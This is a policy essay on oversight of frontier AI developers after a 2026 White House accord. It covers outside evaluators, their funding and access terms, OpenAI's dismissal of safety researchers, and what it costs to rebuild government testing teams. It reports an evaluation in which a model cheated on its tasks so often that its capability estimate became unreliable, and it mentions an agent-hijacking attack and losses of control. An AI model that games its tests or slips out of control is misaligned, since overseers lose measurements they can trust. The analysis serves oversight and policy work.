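On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks, and the companies agreed on dates for them at a White House meeting on 3 December, as CNA reported:

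1. Internal controls monitor each model's abilities and alignment, and keep it from breaking into other systems. Companies should have minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work. The deadline for forming it is 31 December 2026.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks them too. Companies should hire one by the same date.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes any problems. Companies "will aim" for it to meet by 31 January 2027.

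Each company forms its own committee from its directors, so the committee is not a national watchdog. Trump also talked about naming around ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). That idea may have become the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced five days later.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding". The four layers include no penalty for a company that misses a deadline or ignores its auditor, no requirement to publish what auditors find, and no test of an auditor's independence. The Associated Press noted in November that the administration hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. The December meeting set dates, which at least make it possible to see which companies are late.

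The auditor's task has a less obvious weakness. Under the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended". Suppose a company intends to review one in ten of its agents' transcripts. An auditor could confirm that it does so without considering whether one in ten is enough. Officials also wouldn't learn from such an audit which company's model is best at hacking, or how far behind the Chinese models are.

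The pact has probably had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked the pact to agreements with four outside evaluators in November. But companies had already taken some of the promised measures before signing, so it is hard to know how much they would have done without it.

### Three evaluators and their money

METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are three of the four evaluators in OpenAI's November agreements, and they do rather different work.

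METR began by measuring what AI agents can do on a computer and now also investigates incidents and tests companies' monitoring. Most of its income comes from donations, including from the UK institute, and it also has a small paid contract with the European AI Office. METR doesn't charge for assessments, and it accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from frontier companies' employees, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates.

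Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. It generally asks clients to pay market rates, and it refuses any fee that depends on the result, according to Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). In January 2026 it announced a move from non-profit status to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, saying that a non-profit would find it hard to meet growing demand (Apollo Research, 2026). It raised money from investors and set up a separate team to sell tools for monitoring AI agents.

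Transluce, a research lab started with philanthropic money, is doing the work closest to an ordinary audit. OpenAI gave it models, data, computing power and six weeks to examine the quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

Apollo's model is easier to expand, because each new client brings in money. But a paid evaluator has a reason not to upset its clients, especially if it also hopes to sell them software. Apollo reserves two board seats for independent directors who can put its mission first, which may help. METR avoids fees but depends on donors, who may have their own interests. In September a Substack writer alleged that foundations holding Anthropic shares were behind METR's funding. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s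 AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Those foundations don't appear on METR's list of donors, but the list is incomplete. Publishing the size and date of every large gift, as Epoch AI does, would make such claims easier to check.

### Two evaluations from 2026

In June METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), the model's raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The model cheated so often that the answer depended almost entirely on how METR counted the cheating:

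| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores from OpenAI. This judgement is reasonable but not fully independent of the company.

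The agreement also gave OpenAI a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR understood the review as a check for confidential material and changed none of its conclusions because of it. But METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight that the public could rely on.

The terms for Claude Opus 5.5 in September were similar. METR had ten business days of remote access and used five tasks to test whether AI was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic. The agreement was unpaid, and Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved it. Anthropic reported that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling in the pace of development due to AI, and described the outside testing as consistent with this.

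METR returned to the question in November with much deeper access. It found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the September estimate as at least 1.5 times, which is consistent with the November one. But the November estimate used data on unreleased models, and Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher, concluded from it that Anthropic had probably already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic redacted the analysis of what might slow progress, and METR disclosed that the redactions included some of the findings most important to its conclusions.

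### Access that a company can take back

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was a pilot study of whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without permission. The companies could not veto the report, but any of them could have silently withdrawn before approving the use of its private information, and readers might never have known. METR was unusually frank about how its need for good relations with companies influenced its decisions. It avoided inviting comparisons between them and sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither "solidly defensible" nor especially relevant.

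Terms have improved since then, at least at Anthropic. Six METR researchers now have office space, company laptops and access close to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up its right to block their reports and can ask them to remove only narrow categories of information, such as customer data. Most evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, needs permission to publish.

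Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place inspectors inside large banks. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, too small and entirely dependent on permission. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them.

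Critics are right that METR is close to Anthropic, but its record suggests that it can still criticise the company. In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's small size looks like a stronger objection. Putting six people inside each of the six companies that signed the accord would take 36 people, more than METR's listed technical staff.

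The problem of permission is harder to solve by hiring. Unlike a bank, which can't make its supervisors leave, an AI company can end an evaluation whenever it likes unless a law or contract prevents it.

### The OpenAI dismissals

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to follow Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access. Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI had let METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, examine internal records for that investigation.

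Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI. He wrote that managers told him he was fired over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "Talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed he was actually fired for warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, which he denied, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

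OpenAI says an investigation found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also maintained that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside firm (Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). In a staff memo, a research leader wrote that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which included keeping its promise on outside evaluators.

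Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI has not publicly described what the three did, though it may have legal reasons for that, and the researchers have an interest in how people see their dismissal. Whichever account is right, employees who don't know what they may share will probably tell outside evaluators less. The letter asked OpenAI to set clear rules for working with outside safety groups, which would be useful even if the dismissals were justified.

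Korbak and Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That hasn't fully happened, since METR was one of the four evaluators that signed agreements on 16 November. But the first phase covers misbehaviour in a single large training run, which is narrower than METR had proposed. Apollo gets a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI can't demand redactions just because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal.

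These terms are better than those of a ten-day test, but Mowshowitz points out that evaluators have no access to internal chat and can speak only to certain people. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. All three former employees regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise.

### Which tests need a government

Some evaluation work needs very little from the state, and private bodies may well do it better:

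| Task | What private evaluators can do | What a government can add |
|---|---|---|
| General ability of public models | Nearly all of it | Regular coverage and comparisons |
| Safeguards inside companies | A lot, when invited | A legal right to look, if Congress grants one |
| Chinese models with public weights | Most technical tests | Intelligence about developers and hidden behaviour |
| Weapons-related abilities | Tests based on open science | Secret knowledge of what attackers lack |
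| Classified government systems | Little without clearance | Access, clearance and responsibility |

Developers and private evaluators can most clearly replace government teams on general capability tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) used models that anyone can buy in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Evaluators inside a company can also find problems that a government's usual pre-release test would miss. In September, Apollo Research argued in *Our blog* that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development.

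Private evaluators can cover some foreign models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists three evaluations done without company involvement, all of Chinese models. But the last dates from June 2025, and METR mainly studies loss of control. The US centre evaluated three more Chinese models in 2026 because the administration had made them a priority. Donors could fund the same work, but nobody can require them to do so.

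Private evaluators who test AI systems for weapons risks lack the classified knowledge that government scientists have. Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 could help make known chemical or biological weapons but not novel ones. An outside biologist could check much of that reasoning, but not against classified research. Evaluators also have to protect what they learn. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key in March that gave access to public models, and had later probed its public-facing systems. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but the incidents are a reason to be careful about giving weapons data to a small non-profit.

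Government testers have also found flaws without relying on secret knowledge. In 2025 the US centre, CAISI, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that at first seemed useless to an attacker. The team combined them with an agent-hijacking attack and took control of the agent's computer session about half the time (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025). A good private security firm might have done the same.

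Being a government body doesn't guarantee access either. The UK institute could not verify that the final safeguards on GPT-5.5 worked, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's assurance. But a government, unlike METR, can attach consequences to a finding. In November, for example, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and what its attorney general described as dozens of other losses of control.

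### Judging reports and buying tests

A government with no technical staff could read an auditor's conclusions but would have trouble judging them. For example, METR produced estimates of 11 hours and 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs. An official who saw only the lower figure would think the model far less capable than one who saw only the higher figure. METR explained the problem openly, but an evaluator competing for a developer's business might report only the more convenient number. Apollo's published norms include trying to prevent a "race to the bottom" in evaluation quality, so evaluators themselves seem to think this could happen.

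Buying tests directly would give officials more control than reading reports that a company has paid for. They would still have to specify which version of the model to test, with which safeguards, how many attempts to count and what to do about cheating. A vague contract could produce an accurate report that doesn't tell officials what they need to know. The UK institute and the European AI Office both pay METR, but they have technical staff who can specify what they need and dispute the results.

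The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that a government-run assessment could be quicker to set up and more independent than a private industry built from scratch, since there are only about five frontier developers. The institute was responding to OpenAI's June proposal, which would require the US centre to test models before release. Developers could go ahead if the centre missed a deadline, so the requirement would have little effect if the centre couldn't keep up.

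A small government team could learn a lot from private evaluations by rerunning some of them. Suppose an auditor submits 30 results and three are seriously wrong. If government testers rerun five chosen at random, they have a 43% chance of including at least one of the bad results. Rerunning ten raises the chance to 72%. The possibility of a rerun would also give the auditor a reason to be careful. But the testers would need access to the same version of the model and enough skill to tell an auditor's mistake from their own.

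## What rebuilding costs in money and time

A government can check a private evaluator's work only if it still has people who can test models, or can hire some quickly. No government seems to have closed a national AI evaluation team and then rebuilt it, so any cost estimate has to rely on indirect evidence. Two think tanks have estimated what a larger US centre would need. Five public bodies outside AI have lost staff, data or all their funding, and their later histories give some idea of how long rebuilding takes.

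### How IFP reaches $84 million

In May 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, IFP estimated the cost of two versions of the US centre. A limited centre, at $26 million a year, would run basic evaluations and write baseline standards. A fully equipped one, at $84 million, could carry out all the centre's tasks under the AI Action Plan for preparing the government for advanced AI.

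Almost everything in the model depends on the cost of one employee. IFP starts with a salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other internal costs, which gives about $350,000. The multiplier comes from NIST's own accounts, in which internal spending in fiscal 2025 was 1.78 times salaries. IFP then prices four workstreams:

| Workstream | Cost per year | Staff at $350,000 each (inferred) |
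|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, shaping international standards and working with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |
| Total | $52.0 million | About 150 |

The staff numbers assume that the four costs are almost entirely pay. IFP gives ratios for the remaining items, and applying them in order produces these amounts:

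1. Support staff: one for every six to ten technical staff, or 15–25 people. They add $5–9 million and bring the total to $57–61 million.
2. Other overhead: 10% on top, for a total of $63–67 million.
3. Contracts and grants: 10% of that total, or $6–7 million.
4. Computing: 8% of the same total, or about $5 million.

The result is $74–79 million, which is $5–10 million short of IFP's $84 million, so any explanation of the gap is an inference. IFP may have applied the support ratios to two separate groups, such as one operations employee for every ten technical staff and one manager or briefer for every six, which would give about $85 million.

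At the same proportions, $26 million would pay for about 46 technical and policy staff, though this is also an inference. The limited centre could still test new American and foreign models for weapons-related abilities, hacking skills, backdoors and propaganda. It couldn't organise hackathons or work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and it would have little part in a planned network for banks and utilities to report AI-enabled attacks.

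A government that mainly wants to know whether a new model is dangerous may therefore need closer to $26 million than $84 million. The president's request of $27 million for 2027 is close to the lower figure, though officials prepared it before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out.

### If tests don't last

The 70 people who develop evaluations and standards are the largest group in the model. IFP plans to move many of them to other work later, which depends on tests lasting for many years, but the UK institute's expert-level hacking tasks lasted only about one year. If that is typical, the staff will have to keep building new tests.

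If the plan relied on moving half of the 70 people but they all had to stay, the centre would need another 35 people to run evaluations. They would cost about $12 million, or $20 million with support, overhead, contracts and computing in the same proportions, raising the full estimate to about $104 million.

That may be too pessimistic. Standards usually last longer than tests, and the $24.6 million covers both. AI tools may also make tests cheaper to build, since the US centre has already used language models to fill a simulated office suite with files. But a budget that assumes tests will last a long time will probably look too small after the second or third year, when managers expect the people who built them to be free for other work.

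The other assumptions matter less, and some of the errors cancel out:

- IFP uses the same salary for everyone. It acknowledges that this is too high for administrators and too low for senior engineers. If the average cost per employee were 10% higher, the total would rise by about $8 million.
- The 1.8 multiplier already includes much of NIST's internal spending, so the extra 10% for overhead may count some costs twice. Removing it would lower the total to about $76 million.
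- IFP expects the energy and homeland security departments to help build tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. Their share of the work appears in their budgets, so the cost to the whole government would be higher than $84 million.
- Five million dollars of computing would pay for almost 60,000 long runs of the UK institute's simulated network attack at the $85 it paid per run with Opus 4.6. That looks generous for tests through a developer's own service, but it wouldn't pay for a secure building in which the government could run the models itself.

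### A secure place to run models

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* includes that building. This policy memo, which describes the centre's funding in mid-2025, proposes an enlarged centre with 80–150 technical staff. It would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. IFP's $84 million falls within the annual range, but this only mildly supports the figure because both organisations used the UK institute as a comparison.

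The proposed facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, compared with the 16,000 that Meta used to train one of its Llama models. The expense comes from security. Some tests require a copy of the model's weights, which a foreign government might try very hard to steal. The memo therefore recommends that the facility have no connection to outside networks and meet the top security level in a scheme from RAND, a research organisation. It cites research that found no existing data centre or AI laboratory secure enough.

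Unlike IFP, the Federation of American Scientists sets out a timetable. In the first six months, the centre would borrow classified computing from the Energy Department and begin planning the facility. It would get special hiring powers in the next six months. Between months 12 and 18, it would recruit its technical staff and begin construction, reaching full capacity some time after that.

The facility could take a long time to finish, since the memo's sources suggest that nobody has yet built one that secure. But most tests don't need it. A rebuilt team could start with borrowed computers and add the facility later, as the memo suggests, so the cost of setting it up shouldn't be treated as the minimum cost of testing.

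Both estimates are for expanding a working centre that already has a mandate, agreements with developers and people who know how to test models. A government that had closed its team would also have to restore these, and wait while new staff learned the work.

### Two agencies that lost half their staff

The best-measured recovery is that of two research agencies in the US Department of Agriculture (USDA). The Economic Research Service (ERS) studies food and farming, and the National Institute of Food and Agriculture (NIFA) awards research grants. In June 2019 the USDA announced that it would move most of both agencies from Washington to Kansas City by the end of September. Staff had about four months to decide whether to go, and about 75% of those affected refused and left, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Relocation of the USDA Research Agencies* (2020).

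The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found in *Agency Relocations* (2022) that ERS and NIFA each went from over 300 permanent full-time staff in 2016 to about 150 in July 2020. ERS published fewer research reports and journal articles in fiscal 2019 and 2020, and NIFA's median time to process and fund a competitive grant rose from 205 days to 235. Output had largely recovered by the end of fiscal 2021, two years after the move. By June 2022 ERS had 285 staff and NIFA had 323, close to or above their levels before the move.

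Experience took longer to recover than headcount. Before the move, fewer than 20% of employees at either agency had worked there for two years or less. By the end of fiscal 2021, the share was 66% at ERS and 79% at NIFA. By then ERS had 168 economists, up from 165 in 2018, but many of them were new. The share of Black employees had also fallen, from 47% to 19% at NIFA and from 22% to 9% at ERS, and hadn't recovered.

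GAO also found that a few administrative departures could stop a lot of work. NIFA lost seven of its eight budget staff in fiscal 2019. By the end of March 2020, it had made no payments from that year's capacity grants, which support agricultural universities. In earlier years, at least a third of these grants had received a payment by then. Officials said hiring also slowed because there were too few managers to make the decisions. A rebuilt AI team that hired only engineers could easily have similar delays with its contracts and access agreements.

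ERS kept producing its regular outlook reports throughout, because a statute requires them and managers gave them priority. This is decent evidence for giving an AI evaluator a legal duty to publish. But the staff who wrote the required reports were not available for other research, so a duty to publish can protect some of the programme's output but not all of it.

The department had expected the move to save nearly $300 million over 15 years. GAO's *Evidence-Based Policy Making* (2022) found that this estimate left out what staff departures would cost in lost knowledge, hiring, training, lower productivity and disruption. Officials replied that these costs would be about the same at each of the four sites they were comparing. Leaving them out was reasonable for choosing between sites, but they still affected whether moving was worthwhile.

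Employees had predicted the consequences quite well. ERS staff expected 65–75% of their colleagues to leave, and NIFA staff warned of lower productivity for perhaps two years.

The two agencies had advantages over an AI team that closes. They kept their budgets, their legal duties and about half of their people, and economists' methods change slowly. Remote work also helped. NIFA hired 71 people into permanently remote posts between August 2021 and May 2022, which would be harder for a team that handles classified material. But an AI team would need to hire dozens of people instead of hundreds. Two years is therefore a reasonable but rough guess for how long it would take to recover normal output.

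### Rehiring at CISA

CISA, which defends critical infrastructure, is a less encouraging example because it is still well below its old size. It had 3,387 employees before Trump's second inauguration and 2,389 by mid-December 2025, according to CyberScoop, a loss of 29%. The cuts don't seem to have been based on a finding that cyberattacks had become less dangerous. A source familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios, in *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026), that the president associated CISA with Chris Krebs, a former director who had vouched for the security of the 2020 election.

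CISA's staff losses were uneven. "People left randomly from different jobs," the cyber policy expert Mark Montgomery said in Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (2025). He added that a disproportionate number were senior executives. The division that works with companies lost 96 of its 189 staff, according to Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026).

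The effect on relationships was clearest in chemical security. GAO's *Chemical Security*, published in September 2026, counted 214 people actively supporting this work at the end of fiscal 2024 and 52 a year later. Companies told GAO that they trusted the agency less because they had lost contacts who knew their plants and with whom they could discuss weaknesses frankly, without fearing a penalty. One company said its contact had brought together police, firefighters and the neighbouring railway after an illegal campfire spread to the company's fence.

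GAO spoke to only six companies, three trade associations and the industry's coordinating council, so the complaints may not be typical. But an AI tester needs similar relationships with developers, and new employees can't restore them just by taking over the old contact list.

The same audit shows the risk of relying on stored data. GAO wanted to examine CISA's old inspection records, but CISA no longer kept them in a reliable, accessible form. The inspection programme had ended in July 2023, when its legal authority expired, so the 2025 cuts didn't cause the problem. The records became hard to use within about three years of the programme ending, even though the agency survived.

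CISA's leaders began to reverse course early in 2026:

| Date in 2026 | What officials said | Source |
|---|---|---|
| January | The acting director said "we have the staff that we need" | Cybersecurity Dive |
| March | A new acting director planned to hire more than 300 people | Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw (2026) |
| June | The homeland security secretary wanted about 600 recruits over roughly a year, starting after the Senate confirmed a director | MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* |
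| September | About 250 recruits were waiting for security clearances | Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly* |
| November | More than 200 people had joined and over 400 more were due "in the coming months" | MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* |

Getting from a hiring plan to the first 200 or so arrivals took about eight months. Clearances probably accounted for some of that time, but ordinary hiring is also slow. GAO took an average of about 103 days to fill its most important posts in fiscal 2024, according to a news summary that Government Executive ran beside DiMolfetta (2026), *House Democrats want answers on what CISA lost in workforce cuts*.

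The new arrivals may only have replaced people who left during the year. CISA was still nearly 1,000 employees short of its January 2025 level at the time of a Senate hearing on 19 November, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. The acting director had said in March that staffing fell further during a government shutdown. The senators may also have been using an old figure.

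The administration's 2027 budget request would eliminate about 867 posts at CISA. Michael LoSapio, the nominee for director, declined to say whether he would ask for more staff until he had studied what was missing. Candidates with other job offers might reasonably doubt that a post at the agency would last.

CISA is about a hundred times the size of a small AI testing team, and it kept most of its employees. Filling two dozen posts should be much quicker than filling 600, but a small team would go through the same hiring and clearance procedures and have fewer people left to train recruits. Even when the White House wanted CISA to grow, it had to waive hiring limits, so an AI team that reopened under a general hiring freeze could wait much longer.

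### Canada's missing census year

A government can also lose measurements without cutting staff. In July 2010 Canada's prime minister, Stephen Harper, ended the compulsory long-form census, which asked some households about education, work, ethnicity and housing. He did so because he believed the state shouldn't force people to answer such questions, according to *The census is back with a swagger*, in Maclean's. For 2011 the government replaced the form with a voluntary survey that asked everything the long form would have asked, according to Statistics Canada's *National Household Survey* (2012).

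The response rate fell from 94% in 2006 to 69% in 2011, according to University Affairs. Statistics Canada had expected this and sent out 4.5 million questionnaires instead of 3 million. The extra printing, postage and follow-up cost C$22 million by the agency's own accounting, according to *The cost of scrapping the long-form census* in Maclean's.

From these figures, the agency appears to have collected more completed forms than before, about 3.1 million compared with 2.8 million. The data were still worse, because people who ignore a voluntary survey tend to differ from those who answer it, and a larger sample doesn't correct for that. Statistics Canada also removed areas from its standard tables if more than half of the responses were missing, according to the Université Laval Library's *2011 National Household Survey (NHS)*.

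Wayne Smith of Statistics Canada defended the results before a parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca. He called 69% "a very respectable response rate" for survey research in Canada and said he had "great confidence" in the data, but accepted that the lower rate affected quality and limited what the agency could publish. He was probably right about national figures. Small-town data and comparisons over time were affected more, and Statistics Canada had warned in advance about comparability.

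In November 2015 a new Canadian government restored the compulsory long form for the 2016 census, as the American Statistical Association (2015) reported. It could do this quickly because Statistics Canada still had its staff and its questions. But nobody could go back and collect 2011 answers from the households missing from that year's data. Researchers who wanted to compare two compulsory long-form censuses had to use 2006 and 2016, a gap of ten years instead of five.

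A gap in AI evaluation is easier to repair than a gap in population data in one way and harder in another. Testers can still test a 2026 model years later if its weights are still public, whereas nobody can survey a household as it was in 2011. But missing AI results are harder to estimate. A country's population changes slowly, so a planner can interpolate between 2006 and 2016 and be roughly right about many things. At the 4.7-month doubling time that the UK institute estimated in February 2026, the length of hacking tasks AI can complete would grow about 34-fold over a two-year gap, and a small error in the assumed rate would change that figure substantially.

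The census is also relevant to voluntary access to AI models, because Statistics Canada kept collecting data but let people refuse to answer. If developers can choose which models a government tests, more evaluations won't make up for the models they withhold.

### The office that never reopened

The US Congress has been without the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), its own source of technical advice, for more than 30 years. The office had 143 full-time staff and closed on 29 September 1995, after 23 years, when Congress withdrew its funding, according to an OTA notice (1996). Other accounts give about 150 or 200 staff, perhaps because they include temporary workers. The OTA's budget was about $22 million.

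Senator Connie Mack, who supported the closure, said that GAO and the Congressional Research Service could collect the information the office produced, the Los Angeles Times (1995) reported. GAO's head, Charles Bowsher, said that giving this work to an agency in the middle of its own severe cuts was "not too feasible".

Bowsher's doubts seem to have been justified for a long time. Congress directed GAO to strengthen its technology assessment from fiscal 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. In 2007 the appropriations committees were still proposing to start this work, on a budget far below the old office's, the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in *Technology Assessment* (2007). By 2019 GAO's science and technology team had 49 people, about a third of the number who lost their jobs in 1995. GAO planned to expand the team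 to 70 that year and possibly to 140 later, according to AIP's *Congress Bolstering Its Access to S&T Expertise*.

Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die* counts 18 GAO technology assessments in 17 years. The old office had produced about 750 publications, or more than 30 a year. The 750 include background papers and other short work, so the comparison is unfair to GAO, but the drop was clearly large. Physics Today also reports that opinions differed on whether GAO's assessments were as good.

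The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* points out that the office still exists in law, because Congress stopped funding it but never repealed its statute. In 2019 the House approved $6 million to revive the office, but the final spending law left the money out. A statute for the US centre could fail in the same way, because Congress could end the centre's funding without repealing the statute.

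This case offers little evidence of how hard the technical work of rebuilding would have been. The office wrote studies with help from outside experts and didn't need secret test questions or early access to anyone's products. Its old reports can still be read. Congress could probably have rebuilt it in a few years, but never agreed to fund it. Governments can change their minds much faster, perhaps especially when they are under attack, since CISA's hiring drive began within about a year of the main cuts.

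### An illustration: closing a $10 million team for two years

A simple calculation can combine these costs. The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast. By IFP's ratios, $10 million a year pays for 22 people along with their overhead, contracts and computing. Suppose a government closes such a team for two years and then reopens it at the same size:

| Item | Assumption | Effect on the budget |
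|---|---|---|
| Running costs | $10 million a year for two years | Saves $20.0 million |
| Closing | Leave payments and cancelled contracts | Costs $1.0 million |
| Rehiring | Recruitment and clearances for 22 people at $50,000 each | Costs $1.1 million |
| Rebuilding tests | Ten extra engineers for a year at $350,000 each | Costs $3.5 million |
| Net result | | Saves $14.4 million |

The closure saves money even after counting the cost of rebuilding. A budget officer who left out the costs of rehiring and rebuilding tests, much as USDA left out the cost of staff departures, would overstate the saving by about 32%.

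The government also goes without measurements. If the new team needs six months to hire, train and set up access before it produces anything reliable, the gap is 30 months. Spread over those 30 months, $14.4 million is $480,000 a month, so the closure is worthwhile only if a month of measurement is worth less than about that much to the government.

Changing the assumptions about rebuilding moves that figure, but not very far:

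| Changed assumption | Break-even value of one month |
|---|---|
| None | $480,000 |
| The old tests still work, and one engineer can repair them in a year | $585,000 |
| Rebuilding the tests takes 20 engineers instead of ten | $363,000 |
| Recovery takes two years, as it did at the farm research agencies | $300,000 |

How long tests last greatly affects IFP's annual budget but matters much less here. Only the loss of a secure computing facility would reverse the budget result. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that replacing one would cost at least $155 million, nearly eight times the gross saving, but a $10 million team is unlikely to have such a facility.

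The result depends on the value of a month of measurement, which is also the hardest assumption to check. Suppose an AI-enabled attack would cause $1 billion of damage. If regular testing lowers the chance of that attack by one in 10,000 each month, a month of measurement is worth $100,000, and closing the team saves money. If it lowers the chance by one in 1,000, a month is worth $1 million, and closing the team costs more than it saves. Nobody has the evidence to say which of these reductions is closer to the truth.

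The team's value also depends on what officials do with its results. It may not be worth $480,000 a month if officials ignore its warnings, or if a private evaluator or an allied government would have given the same warnings just as early. If it is the only team able to test a model for a particular weapons risk, and officials will act on what it finds, a month of its work could easily be worth several million dollars.

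A government that can't settle on a value could keep a few core staff instead of closing the team. Five people would cost about $2.3 million a year by IFP's ratios. Suppose they kept enough tests working to halve the rebuilding cost, and closing and rehiring costs applied only to the 17 people who left. The government would then save about $12.1 million over the two years, $2.3 million less than if it had closed the team. For less than $100,000 a month, it would still have five people who could test the most worrying models and train recruits when the team grew again.
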